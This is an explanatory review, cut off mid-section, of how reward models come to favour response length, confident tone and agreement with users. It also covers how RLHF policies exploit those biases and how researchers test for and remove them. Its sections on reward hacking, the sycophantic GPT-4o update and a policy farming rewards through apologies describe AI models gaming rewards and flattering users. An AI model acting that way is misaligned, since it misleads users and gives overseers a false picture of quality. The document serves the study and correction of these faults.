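# Spurious Directions in Reward-Model Embeddings: Response Length, Agreeable Tone and How to Remove Them

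## How a linear reward head scores an answer, and how length enters the score

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answer to a prompt. The score, called the reward, is a single number that estimates how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of making a language model's answers more like the ones people prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into steps: developers train a language model to answer users' questions, collect human preferences between answers, train a reward model on those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Researchers call the language model in the last step the policy.

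Reward models imperfectly approximate human judgment, and they often give higher scores for attributes that do not in themselves make an answer better, such as length, a confident tone or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). A policy trained on such a reward can raise its score by producing more of the attribute without answering any better, which is a form of reward hacking. One line of research looks for the attribute as a direction in the space of vectors from which the reward model computes its score, and tries to remove that direction.

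### From preference pairs to a score

The training data for a reward model are preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, and a person (or sometimes another AI model) has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model has to turn these either-or judgments into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

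P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.007 when the chosen answer leads by 5 and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Lambert shows that minimizing the loss is equivalent to finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

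The network that produces the scores is usually a language model with a new last layer. The model reads the prompt and answer and computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, at every token (a word or piece of a word). Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, take the list from the final layer at the last real token, where the model has read the whole text. This list is the embedding, written h. The new last layer, the reward head, is a list of weights w of the same length, and the score is the weighted sum

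r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula plus a constant b, which cancels when two scores are compared.

If an attribute lies along a single direction in the embedding space, its contribution to the score is easy to isolate because the head is linear. Let p be a unit vector pointing from the embeddings of short answers towards those of long ones. Then p·h measures an answer's length as represented in the embedding, and w·p is the weight the head puts on length. The score is exactly the sum of (w·p)(p·h) and a remainder that does not depend on p·h. A direction is spurious if the head gives it weight even though its attribute does not itself make an answer better.

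The practice of writing a reward as a weighted sum of features comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behavior. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert driver maximizes a reward w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists known features of the situation s, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The recovered weights would therefore show how much each feature counted. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept hand-coded driving features and used a neural network to learn more from comparisons. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, came closest to the present design. For Atari games, they trained a network, froze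 everything below its last layer, and fitted the last layer's weights to pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze RLHF using the same linear form, with φ taken from a language model without its last layer. They hold φ fixed for the theory, but in practice training usually changes it too. Unlike the driving features in Abbeel and Ng, a reward model's features are learned and unnamed, so no entry of w is labeled "length".

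### Four answers and two coordinates

In a toy example, the embedding has only two coordinates, quality and length, and the reward head is w = (2, 1). Four answers to one prompt score as follows.

| Answer | Description | Embedding (quality, length) | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and short | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | wrong and long | (0, 3) | 3 |
| C | correct and long | (1, 3) | 5 |
| D | wrong and short | (0, 0) | 0 |

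The length direction here is p = (0, 1), and the head's weight on it is 1. Correctness adds 2 points and a long text adds 3, so the wrong answer B outscores the correct answer A. The head ranks the other three pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one correctly. It puts C above B and A above D, where the two answers are equally long, and C above D, where the correct answer is longer.

### Why training puts weight on length

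In many preference datasets, the chosen answer tends to be the longer one. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a separate reward head for length, used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in 66% of the paper's test pairs.

The effect of such a skew is visible in a single step of gradient descent. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward head w as (σ(d) − 1)(h_chosen − h_rejected), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Each step therefore adds to w a positive multiple of the difference between the two embeddings. The multiple is large when the model has ranked the pair wrongly and small when it is confident and right. The head gives more weight to whatever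 separates the chosen embedding from the rejected one, whether or not it was the reason for the choice.

Suppose people judge 100 pairs from the toy example, always choosing the correct answer and ignoring length. They choose C over D in 66 pairs, with an embedding difference of (1, 3), and A over B in the other 34, with a difference of (1, −3). The average difference is (1, 0.96). If the head starts at (0, 0), its first training step goes in that direction and gives length almost as much weight as quality. Longer training shifts the balance towards quality but doesn't bring the weight on length to zero. For any fixed weight on quality from zero upwards, the weight on length that minimizes the loss lies between 0.11 and 0.22, because a small positive weight on length lowers the total loss on the 66 pairs by more than it raises the total loss on the 34.

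Unlike the toy embedding, a real reward model's embedding has no clean coordinate for quality. Length is easy to read off it, but whether a proof is sound or a date is correct may be hard to read off. If the head in the toy data cannot detect quality at all, putting weight on length still lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.641, and the head picks the chosen answer 66% of the time instead of 50%. The ordinary reward model in *ODIN* shows the same pattern. It picked the chosen answer in 86.8% of the test pairs where that answer was longer, but in 39.3% of those where it was shorter, which is worse than chance.

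The update also grows with the distance between the two embeddings. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that, within each group, pairs whose embeddings lay far apart produced much larger updates. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, pairs that test reasoning had the closest embeddings and the weakest updates, since a correct solution and one with a single critical error look nearly alike. In the toy example, the pair A over D isolates quality because both answers are short, but its embeddings are only 1 apart. The embeddings for C over D, where length and quality change together, are 3.2 apart. At the same prediction error, C over D therefore moves the head about three times as far as A over D, even though it is less informative.

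Some training data cannot separate quality from length. If every training pair were C over D, the heads (5, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 5/3) would all give the chosen answer a lead of 5 and have the same loss, even though the first rewards only quality and the last only length. More pairs of the same kind would not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Real data can come close to this extreme. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), whose outputs were generated at different quality levels, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of cases.

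The evidence suggests that length itself often sways the people who make the choices to some degree. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people who had first said in a survey how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and safety. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and other features that the survey never mentioned were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to match the attributes it did mention. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer, even where the longer answers were no safer. Neither result proves that length caused people's preferences, because longer answers often contain more that is useful. The cause makes no difference to the reward head, since *Patterning in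 Practice* (2026) describes the surface cues that a reward model learns as real predictors of the chosen answer in its training data.

The skew also varies between datasets. In the data of *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so a head could learn little from length. The weight on length can also be negative. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that an older one favored wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, penalized them.

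Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor check for this problem, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and carry the same correlation. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. In one task, a robot arm had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so the learned reward favored continuing in that direction, past the mouth and behind the head. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, reaching for a target, performance fell almost linearly as they left more irrelevant features in the reward model's input.

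### How a score selects answers

A reward model affects what users see once something selects answers by its score. In RLHF the selection happens through training. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π is the policy, which assigns each answer a probability π(y|x). The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The reference policy π_ref is normally the language model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

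The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Raising the probability of an answer changes the objective at the rate r − β log(π/π_ref) − β. At the optimum that rate must be the same for every answer to a prompt, or else moving probability from one answer to another would still bring a gain. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The policy multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential of its reward, and a smaller β makes the multiplication steeper.

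Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers in the toy example and start out equally likely. B scores 1 point higher, so the odds of B over A become e^(1/β). The policy then gives B, the wrong answer, 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.5. Doubling every weight in the head has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note for rewards in general. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore produce different policies.

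The damage is harder to see when all four answers are available, because accuracy improves. If the answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the policy gives C 84% of the time, B 11%, A 4% and D 1%. Correct answers rise from 50% to 88%, while long answers rise from 50% to 95%. Experiments with real policies have found similar growth in length.

A reward model can also select answers without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If B scores higher than A and both are equally likely on each draw, the method returns A only when all N draws are A. It therefore returns B with probability 1 − (1/2)^N, which is 75% for two samples and 94% for four. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling the weights doesn't change which answer is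 selected. The number of samples determines how strongly the reward affects the answer, as β does in training.

As N grows, best-of-N approaches a rule that always returns the highest-scoring answer the model can write. Zhu and colleagues studied this rule in a favorable setting, where the true reward is linear in known features and the fitted weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. They proved that for any number of comparisons, there are still cases where the rule falls short of the best policy by at least a fixed amount. They avoided this failure by lowering the scores of the kinds of answers that the comparison data seldom covered.

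## How policies exploit a reward for length or agreement

### Longer answers

Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that answers grow longer during RLHF, and mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using reward models fitted to three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack pairs answers to technical questions and ranks them by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, following prompts designed to make one better than the other.

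To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, one study sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after PPO. A gain within a bucket has little to do with length. The rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
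| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT and Stack shares are rough estimates, because few buckets contained answers from both before and after PPO. With a stronger KL penalty, the three shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's starting answers were already near the length limit, so its policy could gain less by writing longer ones.

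The last row of the table comes from a reward that ignored content, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks when an answer reaches a target length L. Simulated human judges, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting policy to the starting model about as often as they preferred ordinary PPO. The judges' preference for longer answers does not fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer texts than the length-only policy did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The learned reward models may still have captured more than length, but win rates alone could not show this.

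The training data were only slightly skewed toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. During training, the reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most pairs. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one. This fits the explanation that the reward head relies on length when quality is hard to extract from the embedding.

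Singhal and colleagues tried fixes at both stages. During PPO they raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a length penalty or discarded long answers. Most of these made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but none made them as short as the starting model's. The judges preferred ordinary PPO to every one of them, sometimes only narrowly. The length penalty raised the reward only on RLCD, and discarding long answers did so only on WebGPT. The reward failed to rise on the other datasets, which suggests that the policies had learned few ways to raise it besides writing longer answers.

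Changing the reward model's training data had larger but less consistent effects. One method removed pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by the same margins. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, however, the method cut the reward model's accuracy to 53%, close to chance, and on RLCD it barely changed the correlation. A second method added pairs in which the chosen answer responds to the prompt and the rejected one responds to a different prompt. This lowered the correlation by a third to a half on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but the policies' answers didn't always get shorter. They fell from 230 tokens to 139 on WebGPT, stayed the same length on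 Stack, and grew from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

### Agreement with the user

The evidence on agreement is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

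The researchers then tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. In each of 266 cases, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that preference may have been for detail, since the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won in 45% of cases. This was a severe test because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. People who compared the same kinds of answers without internet access also picked the truthful one less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more of these judgments might not fix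 the reward.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others. With best-of-N sampling, up to N = 32, answers were less swayed by a user's mistaken guess and repeated fewer of the user's errors. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' errors more often and became more inclined to give work extra praise when the user said they liked it. In another test, researchers prompted a model to agree with misconceptions and used the reward model to select from 4,096 of its answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when the selection was made by an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers higher. The reward model often ranked a false answer above truthful ones in the same sample.

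A result in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, helps to explain the mixture. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let q be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree. Under the KL objective in the previous section, the best policy changes this share by

q(1 − q)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

where M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers, and Z is the same normalizing number as before. Agreement rises exactly when M_agree is the larger. It hardly changes if the reference policy almost always corrects the user, because q(1 − q) is then close to zero.

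When β is large and optimization is weak, the policy shifts toward the group with the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few very high scores can matter more. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, 1 to 0.5, and at β = 10 the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 49%. At β = 1 it rises to 85%, almost entirely because of the rare high-scoring answers. Comparing average scores would not reveal this increase.

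Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to the preference data. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create it, and in the simplest case it has the same sign as the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing answer. The reward can therefore favor correction even if people pick the agreeing answer in most comparisons, provided they reject it overwhelmingly in the few others.

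In one set of experiments, public reward models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, for each of a set of prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of prompts. In the same experiments, a policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model before that training.

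Recent measurements suggest that preference training often accounts for a small part of a finished model's sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, left one unchanged and lowered the other four.

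These results don't directly test how policies exploit a reward model. The three families were trained with methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues also note that stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the influence of preference training may have entered through that data.

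The answer also depends on which behavior researchers measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already shifted towards a wrong answer when someone in the prompt had endorsed it. The tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later version.

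### The GPT-4o update and a reward for apologies

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, including to memory and training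 data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. Its user trials normally track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. A bias towards agreement in those ratings would have made the update look better in both training and testing, much as held-out preference pairs can hide a reward model's weight on length.

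The episode is good evidence that a reward favoring agreement can change a widely used product within one update. It does not show that any of OpenAI's reward models represented agreement as a linear direction. OpenAI's statements describe signals and their influence but do not mention embeddings, and reweighting the signals could have caused the shift even if no reward model had changed.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this pattern for inflated rewards until training collapsed. This is one illustrated example, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

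### From scores to directions

Most of this evidence is about scores and answers, so we can infer only a little about the embedding from it. For a linear reward head with weights w, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals w·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. If agreeing answers score higher on average, the head must give positive weight to the direction of Δ. But the same arithmetic works for any two groups of answers. The agreeing answers may also be warmer, longer or more fluent, and Δ includes those differences too.

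The prompts on which correction scored higher also don't show whether the reward model has a general agreement direction. Suppose it has one that always adds 1 point for agreement, and that it adds 2 points for a correct answer when it detects the user's error. Correction then scores 1 point higher than agreement when the model detects the error and 1 point lower when it doesn't. A reward model with only separate agreement cues for different topics could produce the same pattern.

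Yang and colleagues found a sycophancy direction in the hidden states of each of three language models, though they did not study the embedding that a reward head reads. They used difference of means, subtracting the average hidden state for answers that disagreed with the user from the average for answers that agreed. Adding the direction during generation raised sycophancy scores on 20 test prompts from 23 to 50 out of 100 in one model and from 22 to 42 in another, but hardly at all in the third. In all three families' preference data, chosen answers lay further along the direction than rejected ones on average. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to favor a similar direction, but the experiment did not include one.

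Huang and colleagues compared a policy's hidden states for normal answers and for answers that exploited the reward. The average similarity was 0.75 among the normal answers, 0.67 among the exploiting ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The hidden states thus carried information about the exploit, but similarity between answers doesn't identify a direction or show that the reward head gives weight to one.

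Agreement may also involve more than one direction. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but a linear boundary separated the modes perfectly in the language model's hidden states from layer 14 onward. If reward models have a similar structure, answers that look equally agreeable could get their scores from different directions.

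## Testing a reward model and locating the shortcut direction

Researchers can tell from a reward model's scores whether it favors an attribute, but they need its embeddings to find the direction responsible. They test the scores first and use the results to help choose which answers to compare when they look for the direction.

### Correlations between reward and length

The simplest test is to score many answers and compute the correlation between reward and length. Researchers can compute it over the answers to all prompts at once (a pooled correlation), or for each prompt separately and then average the results (a within-prompt correlation).

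The within-prompt and pooled correlations between length and reward can have opposite signs. Suppose a reward model scores three definitions of a word, 50, 100 and 150 words long, at 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. It scores three essays on another prompt, 450, 500 and 550 words long, at 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8. The within-prompt correlation is −1 for both prompts, because the score falls by 0.2 with every 50 extra words. The pooled correlation is +0.95, because the essays are longer than the definitions and score higher.

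The gap between the two prompts may mean nothing, since a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling chooses among answers to one prompt, and in the KL objective any part of the score that all answers to a prompt share cancels out. A policy can therefore exploit only score differences between answers to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues used their five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of typical chatbot requests. For these answers, the pooled correlation averaged 0.32 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10.

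A pooled correlation can even suggest a length effect where there is none. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tested whether a score computed from attention heads, which are components inside a language model, tracked the fairness of an answer or only its length. The answers came from groups with different prompts, and average length differed between groups by a factor of about 38. These group differences produced a pooled correlation of −0.76 between the score and length, and the study rejected the length explanation.

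A within-prompt correlation avoids this error but doesn't show that length causes the higher reward, because the longer answers to a prompt may also be more complete.

### Accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Another test uses ordinary preference pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) splits the test pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer, and reports accuracy on each group. A reward model that simply favors length does well on the first group and badly on the second. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies AI judges of answers about images, subtracts the accuracy on the second group from the accuracy on the first. A positive result means the judge leans towards long answers, and a negative result means it leans towards short ones.

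For the ordinary reward model in *ODIN*, the difference is 47.5 percentage points. Little of this shows in its overall accuracy of about 71%, because the longer answer was chosen in two thirds of the test pairs. If the longer answer were chosen in only half of the pairs, the model would score 63%.

The two groups in the split contain different pairs, which may differ in more than length. Perhaps the longer chosen answers are usually much better than the rejected ones, while the shorter chosen answers are only slightly better. A reward model that ignores length would then still be more accurate on pairs with a longer chosen answer. To rule this out, researchers have to change an answer's length and keep everything else the same.

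### Answers that differ only in length

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute on a reward model as

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where y(1) and y(0) are the same answer to prompt x with and without the attribute. Datasets don't contain such pairs, but a language model can produce them by rewriting answers. The difficulty is that the rewriting model also changes things that nobody asked it to change.

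In one RATE example, a reward model scored a film review full of typos at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, which is absurd. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the text again to restore the vowel. The typos stay corrected and the score stays at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

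Reber and colleagues prove that this double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption may not hold for length, because a model that expands a text can introduce errors, while one that shortens it can drop useful facts.

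One check on the method used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since its output should hardly depend on length. Film reviews were selected so that the long ones were increasingly positive. As this selection became stronger, the plain difference in score between long and short reviews grew, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout.

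For several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model called FsfairX with a second model designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. The improvement on length was smaller than the plain comparison implied, and the second model may have started to penalize complexity.

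Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, where correctness is easy to check. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer, averaging 477 words. Each problem therefore has a concise correct solution, a verbose correct solution and an incorrect solution.

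The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. The concise and verbose correct solutions are compared with the same incorrect solution, so the accuracy should not depend on which version is used. The table shows the accuracies of the five reward models before any correction, along with their correlations between reward and length. DeBERTa is an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The other four are newer and more accurate, come from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and are named after the language models they are built on.

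| | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, concise correct solution | 49.5% | 81.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy, verbose correct solution | 83.7% | 56.2% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | 0.611 | 0.369 | 0.296 | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.134 |
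| Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | 0.297 | 0.030 | −0.005 | −0.024 | 0.022 |

DeBERTa performs at chance when the solutions are of similar length, so it can hardly tell a right solution from a wrong one. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions must come from the extra text. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy instead falls by 25 points when the correct solution is verbose, so the expansion alone reversed its ranking on at least a quarter of the problems.

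By Reber and colleagues' standard, this is a single rewrite, because it compares an original text with a rewritten one. The small model that expanded the text may have added mistakes or changed the tone. Such changes are unlikely to explain the rise in DeBERTa's scores, but they could explain part of the drop in the newer models' scores, since a reward model should lower the score when it detects a new mistake. The evidence that DeBERTa favors verbosity is therefore stronger than the evidence that the newer models penalize it.

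The tests also give conflicting results. All four newer models lost accuracy on verbose solutions, but their pooled correlations with length are clearly positive on RewardBench 2, the successor to the RewardBench test set. Their within-prompt correlations on GSM8K are close to zero. AllenAI-Llama-8B would appear to favor length, penalize it or ignore it, depending on the test.

These results can all be correct. The RewardBench 2 figure mixes different prompts, and longer answers may often be better on that benchmark. The GSM8K correlation comes from 64 solutions that one small model wrote without any instruction about length, so few of them are likely to differ in length as much as answers of 171 and 477 words. A penalty that begins only with very long answers would barely affect this correlation. The most useful test for predicting what a policy will exploit compares answers to the same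 prompt over the range of lengths the policy can reach. Even the largest within-prompt correlation in the table is well below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in their reward models from 2023.

### Agreement, confidence and style

To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the answer. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and kept those where the reward model scored the correct option highest. Then they added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The reward model should still score the correct option highest, whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

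| | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a wrong suggestion | 63.3% | 58.3% | 23.7% | 43.1% | 30.8% |
| Agrees with a right suggestion | 60.2% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 84.0% | 89.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B followed almost every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. Its rate for wrong suggestions ranged from 27% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, to 76% on math problems. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions. After a right suggestion, it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without the suggestion. The added sentence apparently disrupted its ranking in general, so its 63% reflects more than deference to the user.

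Agreement can also help a reward model. On questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B got wrong without a suggestion, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the benchmark. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the range was 27% to 50%.

The same approach can test for a bias toward a confident tone. Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer and compared it with a plainly stated wrong one. The hedge lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged one the higher score at most 10% of the time on any benchmark.

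They also found that accuracy depended on whether the correct option was listed as A, B, C or D. The standard deviation across the four positions ranged from under 1 point to 28. Rewards also correlated with how typical a text was of one language model compared with others. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

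An answer that agrees with the user or sounds confident may also differ in length, so a test of agreement or tone should keep length fixed. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this by pairing good answers to legal questions with "hacked" versions that each had one specific flaw and nearly the same number of words. When the flaw was reasoning slanted towards the outcome the user seemed to want, eight reward models preferred the good answer in 51% to 99% of pairs, and seven of the eight did so in at least 74%. They did worse when the flaw was the removal of hedges such as "likely" or "generally", preferring the good answer in only 21% to 77% of pairs, so a reward for sounding certain doesn't depend on length.

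### When a preference for length is a fault

People often want a longer answer because it tells them more. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) assume that an answer's quality is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other properties that do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by the answer's conditional entropy, which is low for repetitive text. They test the assumption by varying one part at a time.

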